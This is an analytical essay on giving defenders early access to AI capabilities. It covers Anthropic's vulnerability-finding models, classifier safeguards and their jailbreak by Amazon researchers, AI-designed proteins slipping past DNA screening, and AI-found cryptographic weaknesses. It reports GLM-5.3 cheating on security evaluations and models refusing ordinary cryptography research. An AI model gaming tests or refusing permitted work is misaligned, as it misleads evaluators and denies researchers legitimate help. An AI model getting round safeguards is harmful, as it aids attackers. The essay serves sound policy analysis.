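The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have been especially unimpressed. VulnCheck found that they had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is a hard test because people had already audited it heavily and searched it with several AI tools, but someone still had to read the 19 rejected reports.

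### Why fixing is slower than finding

A faster search for flaws does not speed up the work of confirming and reporting them, or of writing and installing the fixes.

The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Over that period, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. Some reports are duplicates or mistakes, so the real backlog is smaller. But it is growing much as Faghani's model predicts when discovery outpaces repair.

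In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before details become public, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. The September figures allow a rough test of the first reason. By then, all 1,596 reports made by May 22 were more than 90 days old, but Anthropic knew of only 421 fixes in total. Even if all of those fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, about three quarters of the early reports had not led to a known patch. More time helped, but overload or unwanted reports must explain much of the shortfall.

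Companies have fixed their own code much faster than open-source projects have. Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and within three weeks customers had used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies being able to assign their own staff, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

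Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later announced $35 million in credits for using its models to secure open-source software, including by writing patches. The credits pay for computing, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust each patch. In October, after Anthropic merged its access programs, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) reported that experts still considered repair the bottleneck.

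Each fix also opens a new patch gap, during which attackers can study the fix to build an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built exploits for about four in ten patches. Anthropic's usual policy is to publish a flaw's details about 45 days after the patch. If owners patch at the median speed that Nappa and colleagues measured on personal computers, half of the affected machines will still be vulnerable when the details are published.

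Leaving the flaws unfixed is also unsafe, because other people are finding them. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security startup AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report, according to VulnCheck. By November the ledger listed more than 1,600 of its 7,349 entries (about 22%) as duplicates.

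That is higher than the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues measured, as expected if many people are now searching the same code with similar models. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since some duplicates may come from Claude finding the same flaw twice. But if defenders keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools can find them too, and a flaw may not stay secret if maintainers take months to fix it.

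### General release with safeguards

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its new safeguards were strong enough. These are mainly *classifiers*, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request related to hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Defenders in Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without the hacking restrictions.

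Anthropic therefore gave the public most of the model's other abilities while trying to keep its hacking skill for defenders. It reported that outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent all such methods, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them in time. To help with this, it began recording all use of these models and keeping each record for 30 days.

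Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply an exploit. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocked the researchers' method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic maintained that the method exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

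The safeguard failed, but because the model was hosted, Anthropic could withdraw it and repair the classifier for everyone at once, with no patch gap. It could not have done this with an open-weight model. The 99% figure covers only the method that Amazon reported, so it does not show how well the classifier handles unreported methods.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless programming work more often than the original safeguards, which were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When a programmer at a small company checks the company's own code for flaws, the requests can look much like an attacker's. Strict filters therefore make the model less useful to defenders who have no special access. These defenders also lost the model entirely during the suspension.

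### How much the model itself contributed

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview's two main hacking abilities, finding flaws and building exploits. It combined the results of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps.

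The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Epoch AI found that published high- and critical-severity flaws across 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so the organizations may have found more because they searched more. AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

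The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticizes Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. That is a good reason to withhold the flaws themselves, but Anthropic could still publish how many the partners have fixed, or how much they spent to find them.

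Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them at this task mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. If public models can find many of the same flaws, restricting access to Mythos Preview mainly denies attackers help with building exploits, and defenders outside the program could get much of the benefit by spending more on models they can already use.

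Nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money, because Glasswing has no control group. Anthropic chose partners for the importance of their software, and the partners received the model, the credits and a reason to hurry at the same time. Mosk's comparison with firms that had no access helps, but those firms also differed from the partners in other ways.

Anthropic could have learned more from the June expansion by admitting a random subset of the 150 new organizations a month before the others, and giving those still waiting the same budget for an older model. The Heartbleed researchers did something similar when they emailed a random group of owners first. This might have made an important hospital or water company wait, but some organizations have to wait in any staged expansion.

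### Who gets access

Even 200 organizations own only a small part of the world's software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, said the original program limited the model to "a few major technology companies". That leaves out the about 40 smaller participants, but large firms dominated the list of launch partners. Early access may also help a security company win customers from competitors without it.

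Anthropic's main reply is that the partners' software is so widely used that a fix by one of them also protects many organizations outside Glasswing. This is true of browsers and operating systems. But these fixes do not help a hospital whose records program comes from a small supplier outside Glasswing, or people who do not install them.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's scan results more widely than the model itself. Business customers can have the model scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic argues that this is much safer than direct access because most of the danger comes from people steering the model. The compromise is sensible, but an attacker who could pass as the owner of widely used code would get a valuable list of its flaws. On October 6 the company opened three levels of access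 to security professionals who apply, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, announced in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams to have the models refuse fewer of their security requests. This lets more small defenders qualify, but proof of identity is weaker evidence of good intentions than a long relationship with a known company.

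Google has focused more on supplying finished repairs. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one. With this approach, Google doesn't have to decide which outsiders to trust with the system. A finished patch also leaves maintainers less work than a bug report does. However, 72 fixes is a small number compared with the thousands of flaws now waiting to be fixed.

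All three companies practice some form of *differential access*, in which defenders get a capability sooner or with fewer restrictions than other people. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argued for this approach as an alternative to releasing a capability to everyone or withholding it from everyone. Under this approach, developers can promote wide access to low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones, and by default restrict the most dangerous to a few defenders.

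Differential access gives an AI developer a private channel to defenders. In Swire's terms, an army has such a channel to its own side, while the maker of a mass-market program does not. But the patches that defenders produce with the model still have to reach everyone, including attackers.

### Two earlier head starts

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a false site even when they typed the right name. Kaminsky told the main software vendors in secret, and on July 8 they released patches together.

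The vendors had chosen a fix that would reveal as little as possible. The flaw made it practical to forge answers to a server's questions by guessing a number attached to each question. The patch made the server vary a second number too, so forgers had far more combinations to guess. Experts had recommended this for years as a general precaution, so the patch did not reveal the new method of attack Kaminsky had found.

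Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until a conference talk in early August. On July 21, 13 days after the patch, a researcher published a guess that was largely right, and a security company that knew the details accidentally confirmed it. Exploit code was public within two days. The vendors had months to prepare in private, but owners got less than two weeks instead of the month Kaminsky had planned. The case suggests that even a well-disguised fix gives owners little time once experts know there is a flaw to find.

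Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which also began in 2008, gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In March 2012, code for exploiting a Windows flaw appeared online soon after the patch. The researcher who had found the flaw recognized parts of the code from a private example that Microsoft had received. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

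The 2025 case is less certain. Attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint on July 7, after Microsoft had begun notifying members of the program and a day before it released its first, incomplete patches. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details and later stopped giving example exploit code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. It has not publicly confirmed a leak. Attackers may have found the flaws themselves, or learned something from a public hacking contest in May where a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint.

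Adding members to a program makes leaks more likely. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking something in a year (an invented rate), a program with 50 members would have a 39% chance of at least one leak, and one with 200 members would have an 87% chance. The critics' demand for broader access therefore conflicts with the need for secrecy. A leak of flaw details is harder to contain than misuse of a hosted model, because Anthropic can cut off a member's access to Mythos but cannot take back leaked details. The thousands of reported but unfixed flaws are a particular risk, since Anthropic, its reviewers and many maintainers all know some of the details.

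Neither precedent shows how many attacks the head start prevented. All the vendors patched Kaminsky's flaw on the same day, so there were no similar systems to compare against whose vendors had kept quiet or published everything at once. Microsoft's program protects customers of the member companies, but comparing them with other people wouldn't isolate the program's effect, because people who buy security products differ from people who don't, and both groups faced whatever harm the leaks caused.

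### Defenses that do not point to a flaw

Unlike most patches, the Kaminsky patch made forgery harder whatever method the attacker used, so it offered some protection against methods nobody had thought of yet. AI may make more defenses of this type practical.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover security properties, such as the absence of a certain type of error on any input up to a set size. A computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust Claude. Writing such proofs used to be so laborious that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

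Like a memory-safe language, such a proof can rule out a whole class of error without pointing attackers to a particular flaw. It also spares maintainers one report after another. In some of the libraries, however, Claude first had to patch bugs before the proof would work, and those patches, like any others, reveal flaws in older versions.

The guarantees also fall short of full security. Some apply only to test programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of chip, and a proof that a library cannot misuse memory does not show that it checks passwords correctly. Users still have to run the proved version, but once they do, they no longer have to race attackers to install a separate patch for each error the proof rules out.

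Other general protections can work on software that nobody has proved correct or patched. Anthropic recommends safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in, partly because these measures don't depend on a patch arriving in time. A hospital that isn't in any access program can adopt them without waiting for a maintainer to respond to a vulnerability report.

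## Defender-first release in DNA screening and cryptography

Many of the companies in Project Glasswing could repair the weaknesses they found because the software was their own. In two other cases, the people who found weaknesses depended on other institutions to protect the public. Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA companies use to spot dangerous orders. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In both cases, selected defenders were told before the public, but one defense was much further from being in place than the other.

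### A fix for DNA screening

Scientists can order DNA that codes for a particular protein from companies that make DNA. Many of these companies run software that checks orders against known dangerous proteins, such as toxins. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence no longer looks like the original, although it may still work the same way.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether DNA screening software would recognize AI-generated variants of known dangerous proteins. They created more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands got through.

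The team worked with the companies on a fix before publishing the result in October 2025. It updated the systems' threat databases and adjusted the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon's article on the engineering site GlobalSpec.

The two results don't show how much the fix improved detection, because the "thousands" refers to all the variants and the 97% only to the most dangerous ones, 3% of which still got through. The sequences were also computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked, and some of those caught or missed may be harmless. The companies helped test their own systems, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the tests.

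Outside scientists need the data to check the work, but the data could also help someone trying to evade screening. The team therefore put the sensitive data under *managed access*, in which researchers apply and a gatekeeper decides who gets it. This lets other scientists check the work without giving every reader of the paper a set of test cases. However, the gatekeeper can turn away a legitimate researcher, and an approved user could still leak the data.

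A more basic objection is that the software looks for relatives of proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said it would be a significant challenge to predict dangerous proteins that people might create, by accident or on purpose. The fix helps with disguised versions of known threats, but it may do little against a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database. Design tools will also improve, so the 97% figure could go out of date, much as the early text detectors did. The study's recommendations include continuous testing of the screening tools, according to a summary by IDT, a company that makes DNA.

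### Why a few screeners are easier to reach

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier report on the project, calls DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into a physical object. The AI design tools are already public, and nobody can recall them. But most people who want to turn a design into DNA must use a supplier, so updating the suppliers' screening software protects the public much as a filter on a hosted AI model does.

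Screening also avoids some of the problems with patches and public detectors. A company that screens orders on its own computers doesn't have to give customers the software, so they can't easily compare old and new versions. Someone who wants to find out what the system misses has to place orders, and the company can refuse a suspicious order and ask who the customer is.

These advantages depend on companies choosing to screen. There appears to be no public count of how many have installed the fix. Suppose there are 10 companies of equal size, and nine use updated systems that catch 97% of dangerous orders while the tenth does not screen at all. If dangerous orders went to companies at random, 12.7% would get through, most of them at the tenth company. Making the nine systems perfect would reduce the figure only to 10%, while persuading the tenth company to adopt the same system would reduce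 it to 3%. In practice, people with bad intentions would look for the company that does not screen.

The tenth company may have little reason to change. Screening costs money, employees have to examine flagged orders, and false alarms annoy honest customers. The company bears these burdens, while the benefit goes mostly to people who are not its customers. Software vendors that delay patches face much the same incentive in Arora and colleagues' model. According to IDT's summary, governments should give companies incentives to follow good screening practice and pay for research and regular testing. A rule in one country would not cover suppliers in other countries.

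### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

*Public-key cryptography* lets strangers set up a private connection over the internet without first meeting to agree on a secret. It relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994, Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could efficiently work out the two primes from their product, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. No quantum computer powerful enough to do this exists yet.

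*Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems from older methods, ones that researchers believe even a quantum computer could not solve in a reasonable time. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). This gave organizations a replacement before AI companies found weaknesses in the older methods.

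On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses, or give exact dates. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

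The government's warning had come three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and also protects the government's most sensitive networks, told the owners of those networks to move faster to the new standards. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), signed by eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call but set no shared deadline. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the AI companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, and that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

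Anthropic had been much more open about findings that put nobody in danger. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature method and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. Publishing harmless findings and withholding dangerous ones is a reasonable policy, but once a company is known to follow it, people can infer that any finding it withholds is probably dangerous.

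### What the warning revealed

The December announcements contained no patch for attackers to study, since NIST had written the new standards for a different purpose, but the advice to switch still gave attackers some information. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes a first-day reaction from a cryptographer who had used the advisory's wording to infer which methods were probably weak and which might still be safe. Such inferences can be wrong, and an attacker who knows which method is weak still has much to work out before being able to attack it. But they would help an attacker with a capable AI model and a limited budget choose which methods to work on.

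Saying so little also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. People also confused the secret findings with separate papers that Anthropic had published on November 30 about possible weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

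Outside experts could not settle the matter without seeing the findings. Researchers had formed a group in November to assess reported advances in breaking encryption, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Letting a few of these researchers examine the secret findings, as managed access does for the DNA data, might have reduced some of the speculation without giving attackers more information.

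### Why switching later costs more

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, once a method exists. According to the NSA's advisory, adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose. Switching to the new standards protects only messages sent afterward, whereas a software patch protects everything on the machine unless an attacker has already broken in.

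The damage depends on how long a message has to stay secret. Suppose attackers have recorded every message and can break the older encryption from the start of 2035 (an invented date). A message is exposed if it was sent with the older encryption and still needs to be secret then.

| How long each message must stay secret | Years of messages exposed if the owner switches in mid-2027 | Years of messages exposed if the owner switches at the start of 2030 |
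|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None | None |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 5 |
| 25 years | 17.5 | 20 |

Switching early halves the exposure for secrets that last 10 years, such as a company's long-term plans. It does much less for medical records that have to stay private for 25 years, because most of the exposed messages have already been sent. The only way left to protect those messages is to delay the day when attackers can read them. The case for withholding a method is therefore stronger here than for most software flaws, where secrecy helps little once everyone has the patch.

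Digital signatures, which prove who sent something, are less urgent to replace in this respect, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 cannot go back and trick a computer in 2027. But that attacker could send false software updates to any machine that still accepts the old signatures, so owners have to replace those too.

### How far adoption had got

By late 2026, the US government and several companies had set deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption. New equipment for US national security systems must support the new standards from January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google set a deadline of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but moved their deadlines to the first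 half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

These deadlines suggest that a great deal of work remained, though they don't measure adoption. Even the two companies that had found the weaknesses had not finished. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the warning led Google and Mozilla to speed up as well.

Large technology companies can do part of the work for everyone else, since an update to a browser or a cloud service can change the encryption without the user noticing. But both ends of a connection have to support the new method. The NSA told organizations to list where they use public-key cryptography and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the switch would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations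 short of money or staff. These organizations are often slow to install ordinary patches too.

Hurrying has risks here too. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised a "measured approach" for most users. Anthropic's November papers left the company "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics behind two of the new standards, although it knew of no practical attack. Owners may therefore have to replace their cryptography again, so Otto and others stress building systems that make it easy to replace.

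### The dispute over pausing research

The government also tried to slow the discovery of new weaknesses. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported on December 8 that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

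Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering broader rules under which AI industry researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work, the NSA would see important findings first, and companies would limit what customers could do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Some officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. A pause leaves less to steal and gives organizations more time to switch before anyone has a working attack.

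Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research but accepts that people who find a weakness in a system already in use should be careful about disclosing it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser argues that cryptographers trust a method because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. A pause also wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, since mathematical knowledge isn't confined to one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

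Some evidence supports the second point. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within a few months. If they found the same weaknesses, this suggests that anyone with a similar model is likely to find them too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are even roughly right, a pause by American companies alone could not keep the weaknesses secret until 2030, the deadline for federal agencies to switch.

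Goldwasser's argument is weaker against the fear of theft, because a thief does not need to be able to make the discovery. Better security at the AI companies would address that fear more directly than a pause, but outsiders cannot check whether the security is good enough.

The value of continuing also depends on which methods researchers attack. If they find a weakness in a new standard, organizations can change their plans before they have finished switching. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work, because the world was choosing new methods anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026). A stronger attack on an old method helps defenders less, since they already know they should abandon it. The attack may show that they have to hurry, but it would also be worth stealing. Pausing only the research on old methods would therefore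 give up much less than pausing all of it, though the limit would be hard to enforce because a technique developed for one method may work on another.

The early restrictions seem to have been broader than that. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports that AI models had begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research they would have helped with weeks before. Grubbs considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks the proposed rules could be catastrophic for public research. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology policy institute, likewise argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave the public more exposed. University researchers do much of the public testing of new methods, so filters that block them hinder defense as well as attack.

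### The two cases compared

| | DNA screening | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| **Did a defense exist before the announcement?** | Yes, a fix made for this weakness and already sent to screening companies | Yes, standards published in 2024 for a different threat, but many organizations had not switched |
| **Who had to install it?** | Companies that make DNA or supply their screening software | Almost everyone who runs a computer system, with large vendors doing part of the work |
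| **What did the announcement reveal?** | The type of weakness and the test results, with sensitive data under managed access | That weaknesses exist in some current methods, but not which methods or how to attack them |

The DNA team revealed more about the weakness it found than Anthropic and OpenAI did about theirs, and probably took less risk. By the time the paper came out, the screening companies in the project already had the fix, so the details were mainly useful against companies that had not adopted it. The AI companies revealed very little, but most of the people who needed the defense did not yet have it.

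The two groups also had different reasons to go public. The DNA researchers could have updated the largest screening companies in private, but that would have left out companies they did not know and scientists who could improve the fix. Nobody could have moved the whole internet to new cryptography in private. As with Swire's maker of mass-market software, the only way to reach most system owners was to tell everyone, including attackers.

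## How long a defender's head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers get a similar capability by another route. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Comparable open-weight models appeared 19 to 30 weeks later, depending on how close the match has to be. That was long enough to protect most people whose software updates automatically, but not most owners of equipment that needs manual updates.

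### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers gain most when a capability appears in an open-weight model, because filters and bans no longer stop them. To measure how long that takes, researchers usually test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that reached the same score, and count the time between the two releases.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a Claude model released 64 days before Kimi's weights, which came out on November 4. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use. Selected defenders may get a model weeks before the public does, which would make their head start longer than these figures.

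Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives estimates for general ability. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, instead used an index of hacking tests. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and on simulated networks that the model had to break into by itself (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added results from three new networks with stronger defenses.

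| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Index of hacking tests (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Newer simulated network attacks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

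Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to 10 months in hacking.

The lag in hacking can differ from the lag in general ability because a general index averages many skills, and a model may be much better at some than others. The lag can also vary between types of hacking task. Lawfare reported that an earlier Kimi model, released about two months after its closed rivals, competed well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A long attack also requires a model to follow a plan for hours, which short tasks don't test.

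Developers can also train a model on public test questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

High scores can mislead in other ways. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 on one bug-finding test but did worse than Western models on other security tests. Fable 5's safeguards pass hacking requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered its score if the testers used the public version. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks in some evaluations and broke the rules in others. A score earned by cheating may still reflect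 a skill that attackers can use, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Rival companies and resold access

Attackers do not always have to wait for an open-weight model. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 public, so it had to rely on its filters to keep attackers from using the model's hacking ability, whatever Anthropic did with Mythos. Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5, though, in Lee and Brumley's experiments with Chrome patches.

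Some attackers buy access to closed models from unauthorized resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that attackers were combining hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets other software use a hosted model.) These buyers avoid the developer's identity checks and don't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The developer's filters still apply, and the developer can close the reseller's account if it notices the resale, but the reseller may open another. Accounts with fewer restrictions, such as those that AI companies give to approved security professionals, would be especially valuable to resell. There appear to be no public figures on how common such reselling is.

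Open-weight models are often cheaper as well. AISI estimated that a full run of a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed model that got equally far.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that defenders should use this time to prepare, because they can't keep a capability scarce forever. The first model to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly.

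A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies able to afford it. Keeping criminals from ever getting a model that can help a beginner hack the power grid is much harder. As the cost of such a model falls, the government has to watch more and more people, until it is monitoring home computers. Toner thinks such a policy would be invasive and ineffective.

Much of the preparation Toner suggests does not require AI. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect, help them change their security practices, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. They can also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release of the capability or by forecasting it sooner so that preparation starts earlier.

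On December 1, the NCSC warned that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, similar ability could be widely available between April and July 2027, counting from the warning. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

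Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Some of Toner's readers asked why countries shouldn't slow AI down if they can coordinate, and one called the buffers unjust, which is a reasonable complaint if only large companies get early access. Time also helps some people more than others. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

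Supporters of open models reply that delaying the release of these models also delays defenders who have no special access. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Restricting a capability is therefore easiest to justify when the defenders who have it are using it to protect everyone else.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

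On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many attackers were using software that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. The software was written for testing an organization's defenses with its permission. The NCSC found these tools fast, thorough and cheap to run, but easy to detect.

None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten digital key and an unprotected connection, which AI can now find in minutes. Organizations could have fixed these mistakes without access to Mythos. A vendor's patch does not remove such mistakes, so a head start in finding software flaws would have done little to prevent these attacks.

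Three weeks earlier, officials had said that vendors were fixing far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Both observations make sense if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old mistakes.

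Companies in Japan reported 830 breaches involving unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold in October. But one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of attacks may have risen less. *Double Trouble* also reports a suspicion that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but gives no figure.

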